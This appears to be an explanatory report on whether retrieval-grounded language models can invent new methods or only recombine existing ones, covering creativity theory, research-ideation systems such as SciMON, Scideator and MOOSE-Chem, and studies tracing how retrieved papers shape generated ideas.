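# Can retrieval-grounded language models go beyond recombining existing knowledge to produce genuinely novel methods?

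## Background: generating from retrieved papers, and what counts as a new method

A retrieval-grounded language model is an AI system that receives documents found by a search and generates its output from them. Its best-known use is answering questions from documents such as a company's files or recent news. Some systems instead search the scientific literature and use the papers they find to generate a research proposal, a program or a mathematical proof. Any such output is called an artifact, and the papers placed in the model's prompt for one generation are its literature set.

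People disagree about whether the output of retrieval-grounded language models ever contains a new method, where a method is any procedure for solving a class of problems, such as an algorithm, a training technique or a proof technique. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "new", "recombine" and "interpolate" in different senses. The evidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how these systems work and what these terms mean.

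### How retrieved text enters the output

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. To produce a passage, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Whatever the model retains from its training texts is stored in those parameters.

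Retrieval adds a second store outside the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. Their store was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and a second network did the same for the query. The system fetched the handful of passages whose embeddings had the largest inner product with the query's, joined each passage to the query, and fed the result to a language model, which generated the answer. In symbols:

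$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ the output and $z$ one of the $k$ retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability of the output when the model has that passage in its prompt. Suppose the retriever returns two passages with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and an answer has probability 0.1 given the first and 0.6 given the second. Its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2.

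The second factor does not confine $y$ to the contents of $z$. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans of text would have scored zero. This figure is weak evidence of invention, because clues in the passages and facts stored in the parameters can both explain it. An output can be absent from every retrieved document and still be existing knowledge. In one example about Hemingway, the system needed a particular passage to start a book title but not to finish it, and the language model alone could complete "The Sun Also Rises" from its first words.

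A different design from the same period takes interpolation literally. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, presented the kNN language model at a 2020 conference ("kNN" stands for k nearest neighbours). They stored every position in a text collection as a pair: an embedding of the preceding context, and the word that came next. At generation time the system finds the stored contexts closest to the current one, lets their next words vote, with closer contexts counting for more, and averages the vote with the model's own prediction:

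$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

A word that follows none of the retrieved contexts gets no probability from the first term. It keeps three quarters of its language-model probability at λ = 0.25, the best setting for Wikipedia text, and about a third at λ = 0.65, the best setting for moving a model to a new kind of text. Retrieval here can raise the probability only of words that have already followed similar contexts.

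The formula of Lewis and colleagues also takes a weighted average, but of predictions. A neural network computes each prediction from a passage together with the query, and this computation may do anything from copying a sentence to reasoning from it. The formula therefore doesn't imply that all retrieval-grounded generation interpolates between documents. Most current systems don't average at all. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), the default is now to put all the retrieved passages into one prompt and generate from that, which needs no change to the model.

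Current agents also search more than once. In the systems that Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Some developers train this behaviour by reinforcement learning. The set of retrieved papers then grows during the run, and an unfinished idea can become the next query. Some agents combine web search with program search, a loop in which a model proposes programs and a computer scores them.

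### New combinations, new spaces, and new to whom

In *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models can suggest research directions. They removed the remarks on future work from published papers, gave four models the remaining text, and checked how well the models' suggestions matched what the papers' authors had proposed. The researchers supplied a single paper each time, so the models did not draw on a search of the literature. The study starts from the old maxim that an idea is "a new combination of old elements". If that holds for every idea, then human scientists also only recombine, and theיcomplaint that AI systems do so doesn't distinguish them from people. A useful definition therefore has to count some ideas as more than recombination.

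Most of this literature borrows its classification of creativity from *Computer Models of Creativity* by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009). Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds ideas that its rules allowed but nobody had reached. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. In Boden's example, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, so Kekulé had to change that assumption before he could propose a ring for benzene.

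She also separates two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is also H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. She argues that psychologists care about P-creativity because it is the one that needs a mechanism to explain it. Claims that a scientific method is new are claims of H-creativity. P-creativity is also difficult to judge in a language model, because it is often hard to establish what its training data contained.

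Boden admits that the boundary between exploring and transforming is soft, because any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial. One objection is that transformation is just exploration one level up, in a space of possible rules. She replies that only exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged. In a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Alan Bundy raises a second part of the objection, which matters more for machines. He points out that when a program changes its own rules, a human programmer has usually built the space of possible rule changes, and so has already done the hard part.

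A method shouldn't have to be transformational to count as new. Boden holds that the vast majority of historically new work by professional scientists is exploratory, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring.

Boden thought combination the hardest of the three for computers, because although pairing two stored ideas is trivial, pairing them in a way that has a point takes a huge amount of background knowledge. Language models have since acquired that knowledge. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models pairs of unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and asked for chains of association, analogies and blends, where a blend merges the two into one new concept with properties of its own. In the paper's latest version, nearly every model outscored the 75 human participants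 on each task. The models were still 10 to 16 percentage points worse at blends than at the other two tasks. Their ideas also overlapped, with about one invented concept in five reusing properties that another model had invented for the same item. The models worked from the pairs alone, without retrieved papers, so the results show what they can combine from memory.

*Universe of Thoughts (2025)* recasts the three types as search operations for a language model: change where a solution's structure comes from, change the candidate while keeping the rules, or change the rules for which solutions are allowed. This makes the types easier to program, but it doesn't establish whether a given output is historically new, because each operation can lead to something already published.

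### Why geometry does not settle the question

People often state the sceptical claim in mathematical terms, saying that neural networks interpolate but cannot extrapolate. The usual definition of these terms uses the convex hull of the training data. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates at new points inside the hull and extrapolates at points outside it.

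Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that under this definition interpolation almost never happens in high dimensions. They rely on a theorem about $N$ points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if it is below. At $d = 100$ that threshold is already about 11 trillion points, and a typical image in a standard research collection has 150,528 dimensions. In the internal representation of a trained image network, at least 90% of test images fall inside the hull when only 10 of its 512 dimensions are used, but with 30 dimensions the share drops to between 0% and 14%, depending on the collection. The paper concludes that being inside or outside the hull is no guide to how well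 a model generalizes, since such networks still classify new images well.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, first uses the same definition to dispute the verdict. He compressed the activity of image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and found that four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lie inside the hull of the training images. Similarly, a point halfway along a bent wire is between the wire's ends when measured along the wire, but lies off the straight line that joins them. He then argues that hull membership is the wrong test, because distance to the training examples tracks accuracy better.

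So whether the same kind of network interpolates or extrapolates depends on the space in which one draws the hull. These networks were image classifiers without retrieval, and the problem is harder for methods, because nobody has an agreed space in which algorithms are points, and "halfway between two proofs" has no obvious meaning. One could embed the text of a research proposal and check whether it falls inside a hull drawn around the embeddings of its literature set. But a well-known technique described in unusual words might fall outside that hull, and a familiar-looking formula with one new and decisive term might fall well inside it.

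A new method is better defined by its components. Recombination means building a method entirely from known components. Extrapolation means producing a method with at least one working component that is not in the available literature. The component has to work because a model can always add an unpublished one that does nothing. The available literature is much larger than the literature set, so a component that is missing from the ten papers in the prompt but present in an eleventh, which may have been in the model's training data, doesn't count as new.

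Recombination and extrapolation do not correspond exactly to Boden's types. Recombination is close to her combinational creativity, but extrapolation does not require a transformed space; one new component inside an ordinary style of algorithm is enough. However the terms are defined, every algorithm consists of known components if it is broken down far enough, since all algorithms use comparisons, sums and loops. The sensible level of detail is the one at which specialists in the field would publish something as a contribution, and deciding where that level lies is a matter of judgement.

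### Two scheduling rules

A scheduling problem from operations research illustrates this judgement. One machine must process a set of jobs, one at a time and without interruption. Each job has a processing time $p$ and a due date $d$. A job that finishes at time $C$ has tardiness $\max(0, C - d)$, which is zero if the job finishes early. The aim is to order the jobs so that total tardiness is as small as possible. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time (Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs*). Schedulers therefore use heuristics, which are rules that usually find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

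Earliest due date (EDD), the simplest of them, orders jobs by due date, soonest first. EDD is provably optimal for minimizing the worst single delay, a result that *Elements of Scheduling (2020)* credits to Jackson, but it has no such guarantee for total tardiness.

Modified due date (MDD) recomputes the priorities each time the machine becomes free. If the current time is $t$, it picks the waiting job with the smallest value of

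$$\max(d,\; t + p)$$

The second term is the earliest moment at which the job could finish, so a job keeps its due date for as long as it can still meet it, and after that its earliest finish takes over. (The literature review in Çetinkaya and colleagues has the sort order backwards, so a system with that paper in its literature set would receive the rule upside down.)

At time 0, job A needs 8 hours and is due at hour 4, and job B needs 2 hours and is due at hour 5. EDD runs A first, so A finishes 4 hours late and B finishes 5 hours late, for a total of 9. MDD compares max(4, 8) = 8 for A with max(5, 2) = 5 for B, and runs B first. B finishes on time and A finishes 6 hours late, for a total of 6.

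MDD was a new component when considered as a whole priority index, which schedulers published and named, although due dates, processing times, addition and taking a maximum were all familiar before anyone wrote it down. If a model had produced the index before anyone published it, calling it mere recombination would have been uncharitable.

The history of the modified due date (MDD) rule is relevant to judging whether a machine's method is new. Researchers usually credit the rule to Baker and Bertrand, who published it in 1982. Nyirenda notes in *Relationship between the Modified Due Date Rule and the Heuristic of Wilkerson and Irwin* that Smith appears to have formulated it in 1956, and that Baker and Bertrand do not seem to have known his paper. In Boden's terms, the rule was new to them but not new in history.

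Nyirenda's main result links MDD to another heuristic for the same problem, which Wilkerson and Irwin published in 1971. Their multi-step procedure moves jobs back and forth between two lists and looks nothing like MDD. Nyirenda proved that both heuristics rest on the same condition for neighbouring jobs. They gave identical total tardiness on all 40 test problems, though he could not prove that they always will. Someone comparing only the written procedures would have counted them as two separate methods.

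## The argument that grounded systems only recombine, and the replies to it

The sceptical argument starts from how engineers build retrieval-grounded systems. It has five premises:

1. Similarity: retrieval returns the documents most similar to the query, so the model sees papers that already resemble its problem.
2. Context: the model's output follows the text in its prompt.
3. Training: the model learned from the same literature, so whatever it adds from memory is also in print.
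4. Instruction: prompts often ask the model to combine papers.
5. Checking: evaluators and automatic checks look for support in the literature, which favours ideas that resemble it.

The conclusion is that every component of the artifact comes from published work, so the system has recombined and not extrapolated.

All five premises are empirical, though some are easier to check than others. Anyone with the code can see whether a system ranks papers by similarity and whether it prompts the model for a combination. The training premise is broadly true of scientific knowledge, although reinforcement learning also trains models on their own attempts at problems. How closely the output follows the context is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

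Even if all five hold, they establish only that these systems mostly recombine. The claim that they can do nothing else also assumes that a model supplied with known components never produces a new one. That assumption is about what language models are capable of, and reading a system's code won't show whether it's true.

### Three designs

*SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that revises its ideas for novelty. Its input is a short description of a research problem and a seed term, such as "knowledge acquisition". It can retrieve inspirations from three sources: solutions that past papers gave to similar problems, neighbours of the seed term in a graph of methods and tasks, and the titles of cited papers. A language model then writes an idea, and the system finds the 20 published ideas whose embeddings are closest to it. If any of them has a cosine similarity to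 the new idea above 0.6 (1 means the embeddings point the same way), the system shows those ideas to the model and prompts it to try again. This repeats until all 20 fall below the threshold.

SciMON therefore satisfies the similarity premise when it looks for inspiration, and then penalizes similarity in the output. The penalty had some effect, since raters found 55.6% of the ideas more novel after one revision in the version that drew on similar problems. But the revisions often just added fashionable parts. For a speech translation problem, the model first proposed a pause prediction model, then two rounds later an "adaptive" detector with attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The real paper used a module that accumulates acoustic information until it detects a boundary. Wang and colleagues concede that the ideas often rest on "superficial recombinations of common concepts",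 and that all their models copied and rephrased the context, for example by suggesting "low latency" for a problem of "high latency". In 85% of comparisons, raters judged the real paper's idea significantly higher in technical level and novelty.

Those models were from 2023 and earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a better model doesn't fix one weakness in the loop. Extra terms can lower the similarity between two texts even if they have no function in the method, so an idea can pass the test without a new working component.

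*Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) explicitly recombines parts of existing papers to generate ideas. The system reduces each paper to three short phrases, called facets, that describe its purpose, mechanism and evaluation. For example, the user's paper might aim to support the development of research questions, while a retrieved paper helps people write crime stories using discussion agents that ask structured questions. The model looks for an analogy between the two papers and then swaps their facets, so that one new idea combines the first paper's purpose with the second's mechanism, and another combines the second's purpose with the first's mechanism.

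A novelty checker then compares an idea with the ten most relevant papers it can find. The idea counts as novel if it differs from them in at least one core facet, combines facets in a way they do not, or applies them to a new domain. If the idea is not judged novel, the system suggests replacing one facet with another from its pool. An idea can therefore be labeled novel even when every part of it comes from a published paper. By this report's definition, an idea that passes the check is still a recombination unless it includes an unpublished facet that the user typed in.

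Scideator only partly fits the similarity premise, because it retrieves papers at four distances, from near neighbours to other areas of computer science. In a study with 22 researchers, however, participants used facets from their starting papers and nearby papers much more than facets from distant ones, mostly because the distant ones seemed less relevant. Their choices restored some of the bias toward similar papers that the designers had tried to remove.

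The third system, MOOSE-Chem, drops similarity search altogether. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOOSE-Chem*, assume that most hypotheses in chemistry consist of a research background $b$ and one to three inspirations $i_1, \dots, i_k$ that nobody had connected with it. They write the probability of reaching a hypothesis $h$ as a chain of smaller steps:

$$P(h \mid b) \approx s_1 c_1 \times s_2 c_2 \times \dots \times s_k c_k$$

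Here $s_j$ is the chance of selecting the right inspiration from the literature at step $j$, given the background and the draft so far, and $c_j$ is the chance of turning that inspiration into a better draft. A language model picks inspirations by reading titles and abstracts in batches of 15 and keeping three from each. Yang and colleagues avoid semantic neighbours because they reason that a paper already known to bear on the problem probably won't lead to a novel hypothesis. The system then tries several ways of combining the inspiration with the background, criticizes and refines each, and merges the results.

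The selection step worked well. Two passes narrowed 3,000 chemistry papers to 4%, which included 87% of the inspirations behind 51 recent papers. The researchers had made sure that the collection contained the inspirations. Composing a hypothesis was harder. When the system had 300 papers to search, experts scored its best hypothesis for each problem from 0 to 5 by its overlap with the published one. None scored 5, two scored 4, and 19 scored 3, the score for matching two key points. The instruction premise is true of this system, but the similarity premise is false.

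The checking premise holds for MOOSE-Chem's scoring, since a sound hypothesis that the chemists had not thought of would score 0. The alignment score that Kumar and colleagues used has the same property. But SciMON's loop and Scideator's checker favor ideas that differ from existing work, and many systems have no such check. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 runnable systems reported any method for verifying novelty, though its two coders agreed less on this item than on others.

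### How general the pattern is

Combination is still common in newer designs. The output format in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) has a field for describing how the elements are combined. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes an agent for applied mathematics that retrieves known proof techniques at each step of a derivation. This is sensible if the aim is a correct proof, but it also makes recombination likely.

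But designers choose whether to tell a model to combine ideas. *RAISE* (2026) presents a system for designing heuristics in which the model is shown earlier heuristics, not papers, and told to produce one with a "totally different form". Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Heuristic-Based Ideation for Guiding LLMs Toward Structured Creativity*, list 20 strategies that human researchers use to find ideas. They class Scideator and MOOSE-Chem under only one of these, the synthesis of unconnected research. They also name three that language-model systems had not yet fully implemented: challenging core assumptions, probing a system with controlled changes, and altering the parts of a conceptual framework. All the computer scientists in their small survey rated the last of these very useful.

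Systems can also retrieve papers from other domains, although the benefit is uncertain. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) compared ideas for 30 problems. Ideas based on papers from other domains beat ideas generated without retrieval on novelty in 60% of comparisons, ideas based on papers from the same domain in 67%, and ideas based on randomly chosen papers in only 47%. With so few problems, a 60–40 split could easily be chance, and the 47% result suggests that any gain comes from unfamiliar material in general, not from well-chosen analogies.

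Some papers report failures that the sceptical argument does not predict. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) reports that its system produced ideas with insufficient grounding in the retrieved knowledge and components that did not fit together. For that system, the context premise was too strong, and the departures from the literature were often mistakes. The mathematics agent in *Danus* (2026) drew tools from distant branches of mathematics and found routes that human experts had not anticipated. The paper also reports that the agent tends to settle for references that are sufficient for a proof, and that in one case a human expert had to point out the criterion that made the proof simpler.

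### Theoretical support

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise reason why ordinary training might make a model unoriginal. Its tasks are small enough for a computer to check every output against the training data. In one, a graph connects parents to their children, and the model trains on triplets that list two siblings and then their parent. The model must then generate new, correct triplets. This is like writing a pun, where the punchline comes last but the writer has to think of it first.

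The efficient strategy is to choose a parent first, without outputting it, and then name two of its children. Training on next-token prediction discourages this because the model predicts the parent after both siblings, so it can learn to pick the node they share. This shortcut removes the signal that would have taught the model to plan, and it then has to learn which children go together to predict the second sibling. With $m$ parents of $n$ children each, planning takes on the order of $mn$ examples, while learning the pairs takes on the order of $mn^2$. For 100 parents with 50 children each, that is 5,000 versus 250,000 examples.

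On the two tasks of this kind, training a 2-billion-parameter Google model to predict several tokens at once raised the share of correct, original and distinct outputs nearly fivefold. With ordinary training, the model failed mostly because it repeated its training data.

This result supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. Finding a new pair of siblings means recombining known links, so the experiment shows that ordinary training makes models worse at recombining, but doesn't test whether they can do more. Nagarajan and colleagues leave out transformational creativity, make no claim about reinforcement learning or chains of reasoning, and expect the gap to shrink with more data. They also deliberately kept the graph out of the prompt so that models had to recall facts from memory, whereas a retrieval-grounded system is given facts in its prompt.

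*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests for something closer to a new method. It turns Boden's three types of creativity into mathematics problems: harder versions of familiar problems, problems that need two separately learned skills, and problems on which the familiar tactic fails. The equation $x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$ is an example of the last kind. A model that has learned to look for rational roots finds none, but the substitution $x = t - 2/t$ turns the equation into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$.

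The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. The model improved a great deal on the skills it practised but little on combinations of them. On problems that needed a new tactic, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. It rose by 10 percentage points in one setting, but the model was still using the old tactic and succeeding on the easy cases. The exception was matrix-rank problems, where the model scored 70% before training and 30 points lower afterward, so practice on the familiar tactic had displaced something that worked.

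This was a small model of its time, with narrow training and no retrieval, and the mathematical results of 2026 show that its limits do not apply to language models in general. The tactics it lacked were also already known, though new to the model. The substitution above is in the literature, so a retrieval-grounded system might have looked it up, which would have improved its score without making it more inventive.

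Gangloff (2026) makes the most ambitious argument, in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. He argues that search explores a space of objects whose type the problem has already fixed. When a system looks for a large set with some property, or for a faster algorithm, the problem already specifies that the answer will be a set or an algorithm. Turing had no such space when he invented the Turing machine, because he first had to see that a clerk following a rulebook could become a mathematical object. Likewise, Galois explained which equations have solutions in radicals by introducing a new kind of object, the group of permutations of an equation's roots. In Gangloff's view, more computing power allows a more thorough search within a given type but doesn't supply a new type.

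He acknowledges that he has not proved his premise that current systems are recombination engines, but inferred it from the pattern of their successes. He also grants that every new definition consists of existing primitives at some level. He offers a tentative criterion that can be applied only in retrospect: a new concept is usually short and leads to results that nobody could prove before, whereas a new counterexample is usually long and specific to its problem.

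Gangloff's standard is also much stricter than the one for extrapolation. The modified due date rule would not meet it, because schedulers already had priority indices. If only new types count, most methods that human researchers publish also fail. Even if his argument is right, it leaves open whether retrieval-grounded systems can produce new methods of the kind researchers usually publish.

### Replies to the argument

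One reply is that every program consists of known instructions, so "it only recombines" is true of all programs and cannot distinguish between them. In explaining their own system, Yang and colleagues describe backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, as the result of applying the chain rule from calculus to multi-layer logistic regression. Both parts were old, but few people would deny that the result was a new method.

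The reply defeats any version of the claim that leaves the level of description open. A sceptic can fix the level at publishable contributions, but the claim could then turn out to be false. It is less clear how consistently people can apply such a standard. Two of Scideator's developers independently judged the novelty of 51 ideas and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then reduced the choice to "novel" or "not novel", agreed to consider only ten retrieved papers, and reached 0.68 in a second round.

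Defenders also point out that human inventors recombine existing ideas. Radensky and colleagues say that a substantial portion of scientific progress comes from combining existing concepts, and Yang and colleagues cite cognitive science research to the same effect. This doesn't show that people and models recombine equally well. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared human and model ideas based on the same literature. The models repeatedly combined a prominent technical concept with something closely related. People more often proposed narrow changes, such as replacing a brittle component or separating two mechanisms that earlier work had confused. The replacement can itself be an existing component, but someone who has identified exactly which component fails is better placed to invent a new one.

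A third reply relies on counting. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic that displayed $k$ language skills, such as metaphor or a red herring, chosen at random. From a list of 1,000 skills one can choose five in more than $10^{12}$ ways, so no training collection could contain them all. For their own shorter list, they bounded the share of combinations that could have appeared in training by

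$$p_s^{\,k}\, p_t\, L$$

where $p_s$ is the average frequency of a skill, $p_t$ that of a topic, and $L$ the number of sentences in the collection. With their estimates of 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion, the bound is about 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. On the hardest version of the test GPT-4, then the strongest model, earned full marks on 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. Even if it had seen all the combinations it could have seen and had succeeded on every one, about five in twelve of its successes with five skills would have been new combinations, and nearly all of those with six.

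The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues verified only for pairs, and it uses a public text collection in place of GPT-4's undisclosed training data. It is still good evidence that a model without retrieval can do more than repeat what it has read. But each skill was familiar and only the mixture was new, so GPT-4 was recombining in the sense that the sceptics mean. An arbitrary combination is also more likely to work in a short text than in a method. A collection of 3,000 papers contains about 4.5 billion sets of three, and almost all of them would make a useless method.

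The last reply, to the context premise, is that retrieved papers do not confine the output to their contents. A standard language model gives some probability to every possible token, and therefore to every possible method, unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens, as many do. This is correct but establishes little by itself. Suppose that describing a new component takes 50 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1. The whole description then has a probability of $10^{-50}$, which is too low for it ever to appear in practice. If an apt paper in the prompt raises each probability to 0.9, the figure becomes about 0.5%, or one attempt in 200. The choice of retrieved papers can therefore determine whether the system has a practical chance of producing a new component.

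### What would refute each side

A single example of extrapolation would refute the claim that grounded systems can only recombine. Specialists would have to search earlier work for the new component and fail to find it, and the method would have to perform worse without it. Testing the weaker claim, that such systems mostly recombine, requires comparing how often people and machines introduce new components. Specialists could take methods that people and machines produced for the same problems, break them into components without knowing the source, and count the new ones. If the proportions were similar, recombination would not be a special limitation of machines. Gangloff says a system would refute his own claim if it proposed a new category of object that later proved its worth through its consequences. He knows of no such case and calls his position a bet that could lose.

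The view that the "only recombines" claim is empty would be wrong if specialists, given an agreed level of description, consistently identified the same components as new. The view that grounded systems can extrapolate is harder to refute, because no number of failures proves extrapolation impossible. It would become implausible if specialists traced every working component in a large sample of machine-made methods to earlier publications, but found new components in human work on the same problems.

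Removing papers from the literature set would be a more direct test. If a component disappears from the output whenever a particular paper is removed, the model was probably taking it from that paper. If it remains, the model may have invented it or may have learned it in training. Separating these possibilities requires components first published after the model's training cutoff. Yang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested a model with training data up to October 2023 on chemistry papers from 2024.

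## How strongly retrieved papers shape the ideas, and how far the ideas move from them

If retrieval-grounded systems mostly recombine existing knowledge, their ideas should depend heavily on the papers in the prompt and stay close to them. Two studies tested this. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) removed papers from the prompt one at a time to measure the influence of each. They also compared five ways of choosing papers with supplying none. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured how far AI-generated ideas were from the papers they started from, and whether later human papers were further away.

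### Which papers an idea depends on

Wang and colleagues used ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to generate 45,000 research ideas on 15 topics in machine learning. For 37,500 of the ideas, the prompt included the titles and abstracts of eight papers retrieved from a pool of 24,836. For the other 7,500, the prompt gave only the topic. Each idea had a title and four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. All the papers dated from January to July 2026, and the main comparison used four models from 2025, so those models' training data is unlikely to include the papers, although it may include some of the same concepts from other sources.

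To score a paper's influence, the researchers took an idea that a model had already written and deleted the paper from the prompt. The model then recomputed its probabilities for every token of the idea, with the preceding words left as they were. If the probabilities hardly change, the paper had little influence on the text. The researchers measured the change at each token by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

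$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693, when they have no token in common. The attribution score of paper $k$ for one part of the idea is the average over the $n$ tokens of that part:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\big(\pi_j,\; \pi_j^{-k}\big)$$

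Here $\pi_j$ stands for the model's probabilities at token $j$ with all eight papers in the prompt, and $\pi_j^{-k}$ for its probabilities without paper $k$.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in the text. With the paper in the prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and without it 0.5 and 0.5. The average $M$ is then (0.65, 0.35). The first sum is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) = 0.054, and the second is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.047. Their average is about 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A paper's share is its score divided by the total for all eight papers. If one paper averaged 0.051 over the whole core idea and the other seven averaged 0.007 each, its share would be 0.051/0.100, or 51%. The paper with the largest share is the leading paper for that part.

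A high share means that the paper changed the model's predictions a lot. It doesn't mean that the idea came from the paper, or that the model would have proposed something else without it, because the model is never asked to write a new idea with the paper removed. Two papers on the same technique can also both get low scores, because when either one is removed, the other still supports the text.

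With those cautions, the ideas seem to depend heavily on a few papers. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers were the leading sources for all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper was. If the leading paper for each part were random, those figures would be about 10% and 0.2%. Among ideas from the same literature set, 38.7% to 43.2% of pairs shared a leading paper for a given part, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Groups of ideas that relied on more varied sources were also more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70, though that doesn't establish which caused which.

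However, a paper can lead by a tiny margin. One model proposed a method that adjusts a decision threshold as it learns how wrong its predictions are. The threshold resembled one paper in the prompt, which had a 36.63% share of the core idea, and the treatment of prediction error resembled another, which had 36.73%. The count of leading papers includes only the second, although the idea plainly combines the two.

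In another example, the literature set included the abstracts of LangFlow, a language model that generates text by continuous diffusion (refining random noise step by step), and TraceRouter, a safety technique that finds the pathways along which harmful content spreads through a model and cuts them. The model Gemma 4 wrote five ideas from this set, and the third was to apply TraceRouter's kind of intervention to continuous diffusion models. TraceRouter had 67.6% of the attribution for the core idea, while LangFlow had the largest share for the motivation and the validation plan. Gemma 4 made the same exchange of purpose and mechanism that Scideator makes by design, but without being asked to.

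The fifth idea was to steer a diffusion model with the Fisher information metric, a standard statistical measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. LangFlow received 72.1% of the attribution for this core idea, but neither its abstract nor TraceRouter's mentions the Fisher metric. The other six papers together received less than 15%. The metric most likely came from the model's training. A paper can therefore receive most of the attribution by supplying the subject, even when the mechanism comes from training. The metric was already known, whether the model got it from training or from a retrieved paper.

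The order of the papers mattered too. When the researchers shuffled the same eight papers, the first one received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5%, and no other position exceeded 16.4%. Papers with longer abstracts also received more attribution, but relevance to the topic had no clear effect of its own. Many systems list papers by similarity to the query, so they give the most similar paper extra influence just because it comes first.

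The scores had a correlation of 0.454 with human ratings of each paper's connection to the idea. The human raters' correlation with one another was only 0.360, so their ratings are not a firm standard for checking the scores. When the researchers asked the models to name their sources, the list included the top-scoring paper for 77.6% of idea parts. This fell to 53.0% when the researchers replaced each list with the one for a different idea from the same papers, so the scores do pick up something specific to each idea.

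Some of the disagreements come from errors in the models' own source lists. In one case, GLM-4 proposed using "Indra representations", which describe each sample by its relations to all the others. The paper that describes this method was in the prompt and had 82.7% of the attribution for the approach, but GLM-4 listed only three other papers as its sources.

### Narrower within a set, wider across sets

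The same experiment tested whether retrieval makes a collection of ideas more or less varied. For each topic and retrieval strategy, a model received ten literature sets and wrote five ideas from each. Wang and colleagues defined diversity as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between all pairs of idea embeddings.

Under all five strategies, ideas generated from the same set of retrieved papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated from the topic alone. But when the researchers pooled the ideas from all ten sets, four strategies gave 10.2% to 18.1% more diversity than using no literature, and the fifth gave 0.8% less. The eight papers in a set made the ideas more alike, but different sets led to different ideas. Without literature, the model kept returning to the same part of the topic.

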